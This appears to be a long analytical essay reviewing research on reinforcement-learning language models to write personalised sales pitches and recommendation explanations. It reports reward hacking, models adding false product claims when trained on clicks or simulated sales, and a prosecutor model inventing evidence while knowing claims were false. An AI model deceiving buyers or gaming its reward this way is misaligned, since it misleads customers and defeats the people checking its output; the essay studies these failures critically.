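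Another example, chosen for high personalisation and appeal, is more worrying for anyone writing sales copy. The viewer dislikes predictable films, and the plot text for *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* mentions that critics found the story clichéd. The imitation-trained model admits that the story is "a bit clichéd", but P4LM promises a film that is "not predictable or formulaic". Jeong and colleagues count this promise as successfully addressing the viewer's preference, although one of their four principles is that a pitch should describe an item's drawbacks as well as its merits. P4LM's pitch turns the drawback most relevant to the viewer into a selling point. A product pitch could do the same by promising "waterproof" to a customer who has complained about leaks.

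Jeong and colleagues also trained four models, each on a single reward, and asked people to rate the results from 1 to 5. The raters saw a plot, a viewer's profile and a pitch.

| Trained only on | Precision: machine / people | Personalisation: machine / people | Appeal: machine / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.76 / 4.18 | −11.23 / 3.92 | −0.64 / 4.36 |
| Personalisation | 0.47 / 4.33 | −0.77 / 3.96 | 8.62 / 4.05 |
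| Appeal | 0.52 / 4.53 | −6.40 / 3.94 | 6.05 / 4.43 |
| Preference relevance | 0.50 / 4.44 | −10.61 / 3.93 | 0.72 / 4.39 |

Training on personalisation alone gave the lowest machine-scored precision (0.47) and the highest machine-scored appeal, higher even than training on appeal. But people found that model's pitches the least appealing of the four. Jeong and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without writing better.

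Human ratings and the classifier's scores also differed on precision. Raters gave the model trained on precision the lowest mark for sticking to the plot. It is hard to know which measure to trust, because the classifier may have rewarded the wrong thing, but the raters may also have missed false statements, as Wardatzky and colleagues warn people do.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that developers should combine several rewards, so that each limits the effect of the others. This is plausible, and the full P4LM scores reasonably well on all of them. But the published human ratings cover only the four single-reward models, so they do not show whether people would prefer the combined model.

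### A score for style

In the table's personalisation column, the machine score is more than 10 points higher for the model trained on personalisation than for the one trained on precision. The human mark rises only from 3.92 to 3.96, well within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that people found the second model's pitches a better fit to the viewer.

The training pairs are a likely explanation. If the pitch always beats the plain description, a reward model can get every pair right by checking whether the text sounds like a pitch. Enthusiasm, the word "you" and an opening such as "If you're looking for" would be enough, without the viewer's embedding. Such a reward model would give the boots pitch the same high score for a hiker and for someone who never leaves the city. It would also tend to favour the same texts as the appeal reward, which is consistent with the 8.62.

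Jeong and colleagues also describe a more careful way of making the pairs, but it only partly solves the problem. A language model rewrites an existing pitch to be more convincing to the viewer, given their tastes, and the rewrite counts as more personalised. The rewrite may be more convincing because it suits the viewer better or because it sells harder. For further pairs, a language model judges which of two pitches is more "customized and convincing", which also mixes personal fit with general persuasiveness. A cleaner comparison would pair a pitch written for this viewer with an equally lively one written for somebody else. Since both would have the same style, the reward model would have to use information about the viewer.

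Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar shortcut in general assistant answers. They also used a Bradley-Terry reward model, and their assistant learned to add a short note mentioning the user's traits, which raised the score a lot but hardly improved the answers. An equivalent sales pitch would open with "As a parent who loves hiking" and continue with the standard text.

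The remedy is a reward model that writes a critique of each answer before marking it separately for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The assistant revises its answer in response to the critique, and training uses both versions. This raised a small model's win rate against GPT-4o from about 53% to 64%, after correcting for answer length. A language model again judged the answers, though its judgements agreed fairly well with those of three human experts.

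*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models capture individual users' preferences. The best model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% accuracy in each of the three subject areas. Increasing model size alone may not improve reward models, since one 7-billion-parameter model beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three areas.

### "Not meant to convince"

Jeong and colleagues write that a system like theirs is not meant to "convince" users in the traditional sense, and should instead set out the genuine merits of an item that suits them. But their appendix shows that, to produce material for the appeal reward, they told a language model to "Convince someone to watch this movie." They then asked a model which of two pitches was more convincing "when used to persuade the user". The abstract of the conference version, *Factual and Personalized Recommendation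 Language Modeling with Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024), is more explicit about persuasion. It lists "convincingness" as part of the reward, and gives making users more likely to accept recommendations as one of the aims.

The two positions are not quite contradictory. Appeal has a weight of only 0.1, and Jeong and colleagues assume that the recommender has already found a film the viewer will value. Under that assumption, a convincing pitch helps the viewer. The assumption fails if a shop sells places in its ranking, and P4LM cannot detect this because it writes about whichever item it receives. A pitch that frankly said "this probably isn't for you" would presumably score lower on appeal.

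The study did not measure whether a pitch led anyone to watch a film. The raters judged the pitches on behalf of a viewer they knew only from a machine-written profile. P4LM shows that a model can write from an embedding and that training can raise its scores, but provides no evidence about sales.

### What developers have tried since

Google's later work, *REGEN* (Su, Pine and colleagues, 2025), used data much closer to what a shop would have. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash was given the histories of Amazon customers, with product details and the text of their reviews, and wrote endorsements and reasons for buying. When it wrote an endorsement, it was not shown the customer's own review of that product, since a shop would not have it when making the pitch. Smaller models can then learn from the results, so their training text is machine-written, as it was for P4LM.

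Another language model graded the REGEN texts. It judged persuasiveness by how well the writer could act as "a skilled salesperson". About 35% of the endorsements for office products scored 3 out of 7. Su and colleagues link the low scores to weak personalisation, since the product was often new to the customer. They did not run a full human evaluation.

REGEN also compares a two-model system, in which a recommender picks the product and a separate model writes about it, with a single model that does both. Sayana and Pham (2025), in *REGEN*, Google's own summary of the project, call the two-model arrangement common in commercial systems. The two-model system included the customer's actual next product in its top ten suggestions 12.4% of the time, compared with about 10% for the single model. Its endorsements were also much closer to the reference texts, but it had an unfair advantage because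 its writing model was always given the correct product. Sayana and Pham believe that the single model keeps product and text more coherent, though the published scores do not test this directly.

Dey and colleagues train the writing model with direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a reward model. This method trains the model on pairs of texts, making the preferred one more likely than the other. Software creates about 1,000 pairs for each reader from a profile of their interests, values and personality, so readers don't have to state their preferences. For example, GPT-4o infers from someone's book reviews whether they believe that success comes from hard work or from luck and connections, though reviews may be weak evidence of this.

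GPT-4o preferred the trained model's personalised descriptions to the originals 82.5% of the time, up from 75.5% for the best of the simple prompts. In a separate test, 120 people from four countries preferred them to the originals about 87% of the time. These people compared them with the original and another personalised version, but not with a generic rewrite. Since GPT-4o had preferred even a generic rewrite to the original, it is unclear how much of the 87% comes from personalisation.

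Some rewards are much cruder. *Shielded RecRL* (2026) gives up to 0.5 points for length, 0.3 for relevant keywords and 0.2 for complete sentences with proper punctuation. Full marks for length require 40 words. The boots pitch has 25, so it would get about 0.31 for length, or 0.81 in total if it had all the keywords and correct punctuation. Fifteen words of padding would raise the total to 1.0, and the false "waterproof" would not lower it.

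*Curr-RLCER* (2026) rewards explanations that agree with the rating the system predicts a customer will give. If the predicted rating for a pair of boots is 2.5 out of 5, the text should sound lukewarm. That makes sense for an explanation, but sales pitches are rarely lukewarm. A shop is more likely to base the reward on clicks or the reactions of simulated buyers.

*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) describes RecPIE, a system whose reward depends on people's real behaviour but not on whether the text sells. RecPIE writes reasons why someone might or might not like a place on Google Maps, and passes them to a recommender. A reason earns a reward if it helps the recommender predict the person's rating. This improved prediction by 1.7% to 3.6%, depending on the measure. In a study, 566 participants preferred RecPIE's explanations 61.5% of the time, compared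 with 16.6% for the most popular alternative. Under such a reward, "this customer has complained twice about leaks, and these boots are only water-resistant" could score highly, because it would help predict a bad rating.

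## What happens when the text is trained on clicks and sales

A shop with enough visitors can use their clicks and purchases to train the model. The model writes several versions of a pitch, and the shop shows each version to some of its shoppers and counts how many click or buy. It then trains the model to write more like the version that did best, and repeats the test with the new model's versions.

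Suppose the shop tries two pitches for the boots on 10,000 shoppers each. The one that correctly says "water-resistant" gets 300 clicks, and the one that falsely says "waterproof" gets 360. The next model, trained on those clicks, writes "waterproof" more often, so the next test may compare "waterproof" with "keeps your feet dry all winter". Nobody at the shop has asked for a false claim. "Waterproof" got more clicks because shoppers couldn't tell from the page that it was false.

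### Why the false word spreads

When training combines a reward with a penalty for drift, as P4LM's did, the best possible solution follows a simple rule:

new odds of a claim = old odds × exp(extra reward / β)

Suppose the original model wrote "waterproof" in 1 pitch out of 100, odds of 1 to 99. If the word scores 0.5 points higher than the accurate word and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The odds become 148 to 99, so about 60% of pitches contain the false claim after training.

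Accuracy is not part of the rule. If the accurate word earned the extra half point, the same arithmetic would make "waterproof" almost disappear. Rewarding sales therefore harms accuracy only if the false claim sells better and the reward arrives before the buyer finds out. Clicks and purchases come before the buyer has used the product in the rain. Returns and bad reviews come later, so a shop that wants to count them has to wait.

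Personalisation could make this worse, because a model rewarded for each shopper's clicks could learn to make the false claim only to the shoppers it will disappoint most. This is only a theoretical argument so far, and the two best-known experiments, from Meta and Stanford, did not tailor text to individual readers.

### Seven million pairs of advertisements

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a live trial at Meta. Facebook advertisers can use a tool that suggests variations on the ad text they enter, then choose up to five versions to run. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was trained only to imitate sample rewrites. Its successor, AdLlama, was also trained on clicks.

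Meta already had suitable data, because many advertisers had entered several handwritten body texts for the same ad, keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Jiang and colleagues turned these records into about 7 million pairs and labelled the text with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by the number of times the text was shown) as the better one in each pair. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula, as in P4LM, to train a reward model to score texts.

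On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is partly because the labels are noisy. Texts needed only 2,000 showings to be included, and at that number a text with a true click-through rate of 3.3% would beat one with 3.1% only about 64% of the time. *LOLA* (2024) found the same difficulty in 17,618 tests of news headlines, where even the best fine-tuned models predicted readers' choices imperfectly. It therefore treats the model's prediction as if it came from a limited number of extra readers, and keeps testing on real ones.

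Like P4LM, AdLlama was trained to maximise a reward minus a penalty for drift, in this case drift from the imitation model. The objective also penalised length, because the model tended to write ever longer ads. Even with both penalties, the reward kept rising after the text had started to become repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a second reward model and a small number of human judgements to help choose which stage of the training to use.

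The 10-week trial ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 with 34,849 US advertisers. Each advertiser was randomly assigned a tool that used either AdLlama or an imitation model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%, or two more clicks per 1,000 showings. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is roughly 0.6% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

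Better text may not be the only reason clicks rose, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, about 19.9 each compared with 16.8 for those without it. Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, so having more to choose from could raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

AdLlama's reward was the average response of everyone who saw an ad. A text that 3.3% of all viewers click scores higher than one that 3.1% click, even if the second does far better among parents who hike. The trial therefore supports training on clicks, but it provides no evidence about fitting text to a reader.

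Jiang and colleagues did not measure whether the ads were accurate. Their list of goals for a future version to balance against clicks includes creativity and following the advertiser's instructions about tone, but not accuracy. The trial did have one safeguard, because advertisers, who presumably know their own products, had to select each variation before it ran. But a shop that writes a separate pitch for every shopper can't have a person approve each one.

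*LLM-Auction* (2025) also leaves accuracy out of its reward. It trains an advertising model on predicted clicks by simulated users, with penalties for excessive advertising and formatting errors. The paper mentions that developers could add signals for hallucination and for how faithfully the text describes the product.

### Selling electronics to Dorothy

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for false claims in sales pitches. They gave two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, descriptions of electronics from Amazon and asked for a one-paragraph pitch that stayed true to the description. Each model wrote competing pitches for 1,024 products. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, read two pitches at a time, wrote down their thoughts and chose which one to buy from. The customers' personas, one of which was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, came from a dataset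 of character profiles.

El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the pitch that most customers chose, and the losing pitch is discarded. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. This adds information that the choice alone doesn't include, such as whether a customer liked the opening but distrusted the last sentence.

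The trained models then wrote pitches for 1,024 other products. The table shows how often simulated customers preferred these pitches to the untrained model's, and how often GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation.

| Model and training | Share of choices won | Misrepresentation, before → after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.26% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.93% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
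| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.08% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.52% | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% |

El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different models. Llama with rejection fine-tuning increased sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while Llama with text feedback increased sales by 5.9% and misrepresentation by 14.0%. The abstract listed by ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, repeats the pairing.

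The abstract also mixes units. The sales gain is 6.3 percentage points (56.3% of choices won instead of 50%, a relative gain of 12.5%), while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is a relative change in a very small number. For Llama with text feedback, sales rose by about 12% and misrepresentation by 14% in relative terms, or by 5.9 and 0.3 percentage points. Neither comparison supports the paper's description of modest gains with disproportionate increases in deception, at least for this model. "Sales" here means winning a forced choice between two texts, since the customers could not leave without buying.

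The 14.0% increase amounts to about three more flagged pitches per 1,000, and it depends on one run of the checker. El and Zou ran the checker three times, and in two of those runs the trained and untrained Llama had the same rate, 2.54%. The Qwen result is steadier, because rejection fine-tuning gave a higher rate than the untrained model in every run. But Qwen won only 50.08% of choices, so its pitches became less honest with almost no gain in sales, which is a poor fit for the idea of a bargain that trades honesty for sales.

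The best evidence for the paper's thesis is in its appendix, where El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Training on sales can evidently increase false claims, but it doesn't always. With text feedback, Llama won 57.1% of choices and its misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, with higher rates in all three trained runs than in any of the three untrained ones. Qwen won 57.8% of choices, but its misrepresentation rate barely changed, from 1.17% to about 1.23%.

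The checker is another weak point. Its prompt is about whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct, which is an odd test for false claims. People agreed with the checker on 18 of 20 sampled sales pitches, but that sample is too small to show how reliable differences of a few pitches per 1,000 are.

One printed example clearly shows the model making an unsupported claim after training. The untrained model's pitch for a watch case makes no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model writes that the case has "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, that it is made of soft, flexible silicone. Many watch cases are silicone, and this one may well be, but the product description never mentions it, so the model had no grounds for the claim.

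### Real people, and what simulated buyers can show

El and Zou also showed real people two descriptions of a product, one from Llama trained with text feedback and one from the same model before training, and asked which would make them more likely to buy it. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% from simulated customers. The result is a little less certain than the published p-value of 0.00016 suggests, because the calculation treats all 925 answers as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 products.

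The close match is good evidence that simulated customers can predict which text people find more attractive, but not that falsehoods persuaded people. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, about one of the 49 trained pitches would contain a flagged claim, so most of the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier wording. Most of the gain in simulated sales must also have come from something else, because three extra flagged pitches per 1,000 can't account for six extra choices per 100.

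Simulated customers also never receive the product. They can't notice that the case is hard plastic, send it back or avoid the brand next time, so any experiment that stops at the choice leaves out the main penalty for false claims in a real shop. El and Zou suggest that real users' outside knowledge might reduce the problem, and acknowledge that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style. But they also point out that if people start sending software agents to shop for them, the real market will consist of models selling to other models.

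### Inventing evidence in court

An experiment needs a complete list of the true claims to count the false ones properly. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) takes such lists from the records of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The study tests the same worry as El and Zou's but does not repeat their experiment. One model plays the prosecutor, with a fixed set of evidence, and has three turns to convince a second model, the juror, that the accused is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is almost entirely the change in the juror's belief.

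Training the smaller of the two main models raised a stubborn juror's final belief in guilt from about 59% to 96%, against a starting belief of 10%. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Invention also increased in a task outside the training, in which a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house with five known features. The larger model's invented claims more than doubled in that task. This effect is much bigger than El and Zou's, perhaps because the training was more intensive and the juror harder to convince. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also reports strategic deception by bargaining models in simulations, and warns about training agents to maximise financial gain.

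Wei and colleagues also checked which tactics were associated with larger changes in belief, after allowing for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation and invented evidence ranked near the top, but logical argument also did well. Honest persuasion can therefore work in this setting, but the reward does not favour it over deception.

Not every invented claim was a deliberate lie. The longer models had trained, the more mistakes they made when asked whether particular invented claims were true. Wei and colleagues then trained models to recognise invented claims. The models learned to do this almost perfectly but still used about as many forbidden tactics as before. A shop's model could therefore correctly answer "no" when asked whether a pair of boots is waterproof, and still describe them as waterproof in the pitch.

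### What it costs to reward accuracy

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be honest. El and Zou gave their models this instruction throughout. Wei and colleagues defined permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt, which reduced forbidden tactics by 6% to 14% before training, but the benefit faded as training continued. The models' written reasoning correctly identified which tactics were forbidden, but their arguments still used them.

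Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues deducted 0.3 points for each kind of forbidden tactic, which more than halved the number of such tactics per trial. Models first trained on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini improved further, with reductions of 72% and 61%. But with the penalty alone, the smaller model's persuasive effect on the juror grew by about 27% during training, compared with about 75% when the reward depended only on the juror's belief. The penalty was also less effective against distortion than against pressure tactics, which is a problem for product pitches because distortion is the more likely fault there. The same model played the juror, applied the penalties and counted the tactics, so some of the improvement may come from learning to get past that particular judge.

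The penalty's effect depends on its size and on how often a checker catches the false claim. In the boots example, "waterproof" adds 0.5 points to the score. If the checker catches the claim 40% of the time, the penalty must exceed 1.25 points for the accurate word to score higher on average.

The Chinese search company Baidu has tried something similar on real advertising. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an ad-writing model with different sets of rewards. "Predicted conversions" in the table is the estimated share of ad showings that lead to a click and then a sale or other result the advertiser wants. The quality score combines correctness, relevance and compliance with advertising rules.

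| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversions | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The same, plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The same, plus variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The same, plus quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| All of these, with some penalties aimed at individual words | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate, to 0.450%, but lowered the quality score to 0.658. Adding a reward for quality reversed that drop but removed most of the gain in predicted conversions. Some of that gain may not have been real, because the 0.450% comes from a prediction model whose scores the language model had been trained to raise. The quality score combines three components, so we can't tell from its drop how many ads became false.

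In live use, the final version raised the conversion measure by 9.19% over Baidu's older system, and the share of ads that passed the compliance check rose from 73% to 94%. Evidently, an ad-writing system can improve on both measures when it starts from a poor baseline. Baidu did not test the version without the quality reward in live use, so it remains unknown how many conversions are lost for the sake of accuracy.

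A developer can also try to teach a model why a text works. ScienceBlog describes a headline-writing system that proposes explanations for past successes, tests them and keeps only those the tests support. About 150 people judged its headlines best 44% of the time, compared with roughly 30% each for an ordinary AI model's headlines and the human originals. This is a promising way to avoid gimmicks, but people's preference for a headline doesn't show that it is accurate.

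### Waiting for the wet weekend

The most direct fix is to take the buyer's experience into account. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which several shopping platforms each send a product and a pitch to a software agent, which ranks them for its user. The researchers built the users and their requests from Amazon review histories, so the pitches responded to personal tastes as well as to the request. A third of the platforms exaggerated. They used confident, one-sided language and could play down drawbacks, but were not supposed to invent features.

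The exaggerating platforms took 73% to 78% of the top places. Hong and colleagues then let the agent keep a record of whether each platform's earlier claims had matched the user's experience after buying. The exaggerators' share fell to between 36% and 41%, close to the third they would get if exaggeration made no difference. Users also more often bought the product that suited them. The users' experiences came from model-written reviews, which may describe disappointments more clearly than real customers do.

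*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) applies a similar idea to sellers. Its model merchants rewrite their listings over several rounds and see a star rating that affects their sales. Nobody tells them that false claims lower the rating, so they have to work it out from the penalty.

Both designs depend on repeated dealings. In Hong and colleagues' market, an agent learns about a platform only when its own user buys there, and agents do not share what they learn. That may work for groceries, but someone who buys hiking boots every four years would take a long time to find out which shop exaggerates.

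## Whether the pitch's claims and reasons are true

A pitch can make claims about the product, the shopper, other buyers and the reason for the recommendation, and each needs different evidence. A shop can check claims about the product against its specifications, and claims about other buyers against their reviews. It can check claims about the shopper only against a profile, which may be wrong. Checking the stated reason requires examining the inputs and payments that decided the recommender's ranking.

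The boots pitch includes all four kinds of claim in 25 words.

| Claim | What it is about | Known facts | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You hike with your child in the rain" | The shopper | The leaks suggest rain, but the child carrier was a gift | No |
| "so we chose these" | The reason | The maker paid for first place | No, contradicted |
| "waterproof" | The product | The boots are water-resistant | No, contradicted |
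| "They weigh only 1.2 kg" | The product | They weigh 1.2 kg a pair | Yes |
| "parents love them" | Other buyers | The model received no reviews by parents | No |

Only the claim about weight is supported, so the pitch's statement precision is one in five, or 20%. That figure depends on the evidence the checker uses. If the shop's profile contains the summary "I seem to be a parent who enjoys hiking with a young child", a checker that treats the profile as evidence will probably count the first claim as supported too. The score would then double to 40% with no change in the shopper.

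Statement precision also treats a claim without evidence the same as a claim the evidence contradicts. The claim that parents love these boots may well be true, but it counts the same as the claim that the boots are waterproof, which is certainly false.

### A good reason that played no part

Suppose the shop corrects the facts and writes, "Your reviews mention leaks, so we chose these water-resistant boots." The reviews do mention leaks and the boots are water-resistant, but the "so" is still false. A faithful reason must have played a part in the choice. One way to test this is to delete the two reviews from the account and run the recommender again. If the boots still rank first, the reviews were not the reason. The same test can show that the maker's payment was the reason, if removing it drops the boots to ninth place.

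A choice can also have several real reasons. The complaints about leaks might have moved the boots from tenth place to ninth before the payment moved them to first. A pitch that mentioned only the leaks would then give a real but minor reason, and most readers would wrongly assume it was the main one.

Shoppers cannot run this test, and they may not miss the true reason when a pitch leaves it out. In the film study by Wardatzky and colleagues, people rated five kinds of explanation, only one of which was based on the recommender's actual path from film to film. That kind received the lowest average rating, 3.12 out of 5, while the other four averaged between 3.49 and 3.63. The highest-rated kind was written without any information about the viewer's history or the recommender. The model, gpt-oss 120b, invented a viewing history or a favourite genre instead. A larger and a smaller model did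 the same when the researchers tried them.

Length probably explains some of the difference. The texts with the true path averaged about 28 words, and people generally rated longer explanations higher. The raters were also judging recommendations made for somebody else, and a person is more likely to spot an invented history when it is supposed to be their own.

Two of the five kinds of text came from prompts that asked the model to make the recommender more transparent but gave it no information about the recommender. People rated these texts as more transparent than the others. A shop could therefore get higher transparency ratings just by asking its model to sound transparent.

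### Six generators and the reviews they had to match

Kabongo and Guigue (2025) measured statement precision on a large scale in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*. They tested six generators: NRT, Att2Seq, PETER, PEPLER and XRec, which learn from reviews, and CER, a version of PETER designed to make the text agree with the predicted rating. The tests used Amazon reviews of toys, clothes, beauty products, sports goods and mobile phones.

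The first step turns each real review into a list of short statements. A language model, Llama 3 8B, picks out every opinion about the product and labels it with a topic, such as fit or material, and a sentiment (positive, negative or neutral). In the paper's example, a customer's review of a sweater bought for a sister yields three statements, that the design is cute, that the material feels cheap and that the sweater runs true to size. A simple template joins the statements into a reference text listing what the user would like, dislike and be indifferent to.

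The extraction drops the remark about the sister as irrelevant. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe the sweater, but it removes the only fact that would stop a shop from confusing the buyer with the wearer.

Kabongo and Guigue then split each generated explanation into statements of the same kind. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored how far the reference text supports each statement, and the average score is the statement precision. They also calculated recall, or how much of the reference the generated text covers. As a second check, they compared the statements in pairs using textual entailment, the test used for P4LM's precision reward. The table gives each generator's lowest and highest precision across the five categories.

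| Generator | Precision, language model as checker | Precision, sentence-pair checker |
|---|---|---|
| NRT | 4.4% to 21.0% | 4.7% to 24.8% |
| Att2Seq | 23.3% to 28.2% | 9.2% to 17.8% |
| CER | 19.1% to 26.0% | 8.1% to 21.1% |
| PETER | 18.5% to 24.4% | 8.3% to 22.0% |
| PEPLER | 15.7% to 25.6% | 7.3% to 24.2% |
| XRec | 23.0% to 32.9% | 5.4% to 14.1% |

When the language model did the checking, precision ranged from 4.38% for NRT on toys to 32.88% for XRec on sports goods. The same texts scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity that matches the words in one text to words of similar meaning in another. A score of 1 is close to a perfect match, so anyone who looked only at BERTScore would have thought the generators were doing well.

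The two results are compatible because BERTScore, like P4LM's preference relevance score, can rate two texts as similar even when they make opposite points. The template's stock phrases probably raise the BERTScore too, since a generator can reproduce them without any information about the product.

Precision is low with both checkers, but the ranking of the generators depends on which one is used. XRec has the highest precision in four of the five categories with the language model, and the lowest in four of the five with the sentence-pair checker. Kabongo and Guigue attribute this to the amount of text each checker sees, since the language model reads the whole reference and the other checker reads one statement at a time. They find the language model's results more stable, but a precision of 33% still depends partly on the checker.

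A bigger limitation is that the reference comes from one shopper's own review, so true features that the shopper did not mention earn no credit. If a customer writes only that the boots are comfortable but the laces are short, a pitch that correctly describes the boots as water-resistant and weighing 1.2 kg would score zero.

Each review yielded only about five statements, whereas all the reviews of an average toy together yielded 67. Checking a generator's statements against the full set, plus the manufacturer's specifications, would almost certainly raise its precision. The published figures are best read as a measure of how seldom the generators predicted what a particular customer would say, and they do not mean that 67% to 96% of the statements were false.

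### What is known about newer models

The generators and reviews in that study are also old. XRec, the most recent generator, runs on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, and the review collection dates from 2014. A current model with the product's specifications in its prompt should do much better on facts such as weight and material.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the problem has shrunk but not gone away. The invented viewing histories in Wardatzky and colleagues' study came from models released in 2025. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders built on language models, found a gap between how highly experts rated explanations and how accurate they proved when software checked them. It recommends making such checks compulsory. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often lack accurate information about newly released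 items and users' changing preferences, a cause of the problem that better writing will not remove.

*RecRM-Bench* (2026) provides training data for reward models that score shopping agents. Its checks on whether an agent follows instructions already covered hallucination but missed some cases, so the researchers built a separate collection. It has 3,066 examples of hallucinations about items, 1,188 of other unfounded content and 6,165 with neither. The published shares (33%, 12% and 65%) total 110%, perhaps because some examples contain both faults. These are shares of a collection built to train checkers, and a shop's assistant could make such errors far less often.

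None of these studies gives the statement precision of pitches written by the strongest models of 2026.

### True, but no reason for this shopper

The one supported claim in the boots pitch is about weight, but nothing in the account suggests that this shopper cares about weight. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Factual Correctness*, use the term "preference inconsistency" for praising a true product feature that the shopper does not value. In one of their examples, the system recommends a prison drama about hope to a film fan who likes warm, comforting stories. The film may be a good choice, but the system praises its realistic suffering.

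Their formal definition uses two tests. A feature f in the text is false if it is not among the product's attributes. It is inconsistent with the preferences of shopper u if

f is not in H(u), and g(u, f) < τ

Here H(u) is the set of features the shopper has liked, g(u, f) is how much the shopper would value the feature, and τ is a cut-off. The second condition allows for new features, because a shopper can value something they have never mentioned. The formula does not require the product to have the feature, so a feature can fail both tests.

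The tests can also give opposite results. The claim that the boots are light is true but probably conflicts with this shopper's preferences. The pitch also calls the boots waterproof, which is exactly what the shopper wants, but they aren't. A shop that checked claims only against preferences would keep the false claim and delete the true one.

Nobody can observe g directly, so Wang and Liu estimate it. Software extracts the features that a shopper's past reviews mention positively, and a language model turns each one into an embedding. The average of these embeddings represents the shopper's taste. A new feature, meaning one not in the shopper's history, is compared with that average. The cut-off for passing is a similarity of 0.4, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. If a text mentions two new features with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, the second fails, so the text's inconsistency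 rate is 50%.

This method can miss features that a shopper has only complained about. The boots shopper has mentioned waterproofing only in negative reviews, so it would not enter the positive set, even though those complaints are the best evidence that the shopper cares about it. It could still pass if it were similar enough to something else the shopper had praised.

Wang and Liu's system, PURE, tries to prevent preference inconsistency by selecting the evidence before any text exists. It uses Freebase, a large database of linked facts, to find chains that lead from something in the shopper's history, through a shared property, to the product on offer. In the boots example, one chain might run from the rain jacket through "wet-weather gear" to the boots, and another from the trail shoes through "outdoor". PURE scores each chain:

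score = fit with the shopper × average specificity of the chain's parts

To calculate fit, PURE gives more weight to past purchases that resemble the new product, so a rain jacket would count for more than a kettle. Specificity lowers the score of properties that apply to almost everything. One component of specificity is the number of links a property has in the database, raised to a negative power. If the power is −0.5, "outdoor" with 10,000 links scores 0.01, and "seam-sealed" with 25 links scores 0.2. PURE picks five chains, marking down any that largely repeat one already picked. A language model then writes the text from them.

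The table compares PURE with G-Refer, an earlier system that also retrieves facts before writing. Both used Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference should come from how they select evidence rather than from model size.

| Data | G-Refer: false / inconsistent features | PURE: false / inconsistent features |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 11.2% / 45.5% | 9.8% / 16.8% |
| Amazon films and TV | 9.5% / 31.5% | 8.2% / 14.5% |
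| Yelp businesses | 18.6% / 55.2% | 7.3% / 12.1% |

On books, G-Refer was nearly as accurate as PURE, but almost half of the features it mentioned did not suit the reader. In one printed example, a reader of *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* is offered *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine*. G-Refer recommends it for its picture of stressful office life. PURE describes a socially awkward woman who slowly opens up to others, which is much closer to what the reader later praised.

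Wang and Liu also tried giving the writing model only the product's own attributes. On the Yelp data, this slightly reduced false features, from 7.3% to 6.8%, but raised inconsistent features from 12.1% to 39.5%. So a shop cannot fix both problems just by supplying a good specification sheet.

The size of the gain may be overstated, because PURE selects evidence by its closeness to the shopper's past and the measure gives higher scores for the same closeness. This gives PURE an advantage, even though the two calculations differ and the measure wasn't used in training. Human judgements also suggest a gain. Across 450 shopper-item pairs, people preferred PURE's explanations to those of two rivals between 52% and 65% of the time, with ties allowed. In a separate check on the measure, 15 graduate students read summaries of people's past reviews and judged which of two explanations fitted better.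 When they had a clear preference, it agreed with the measure about 93% of the time. But the students, like the software, were inferring other people's tastes.

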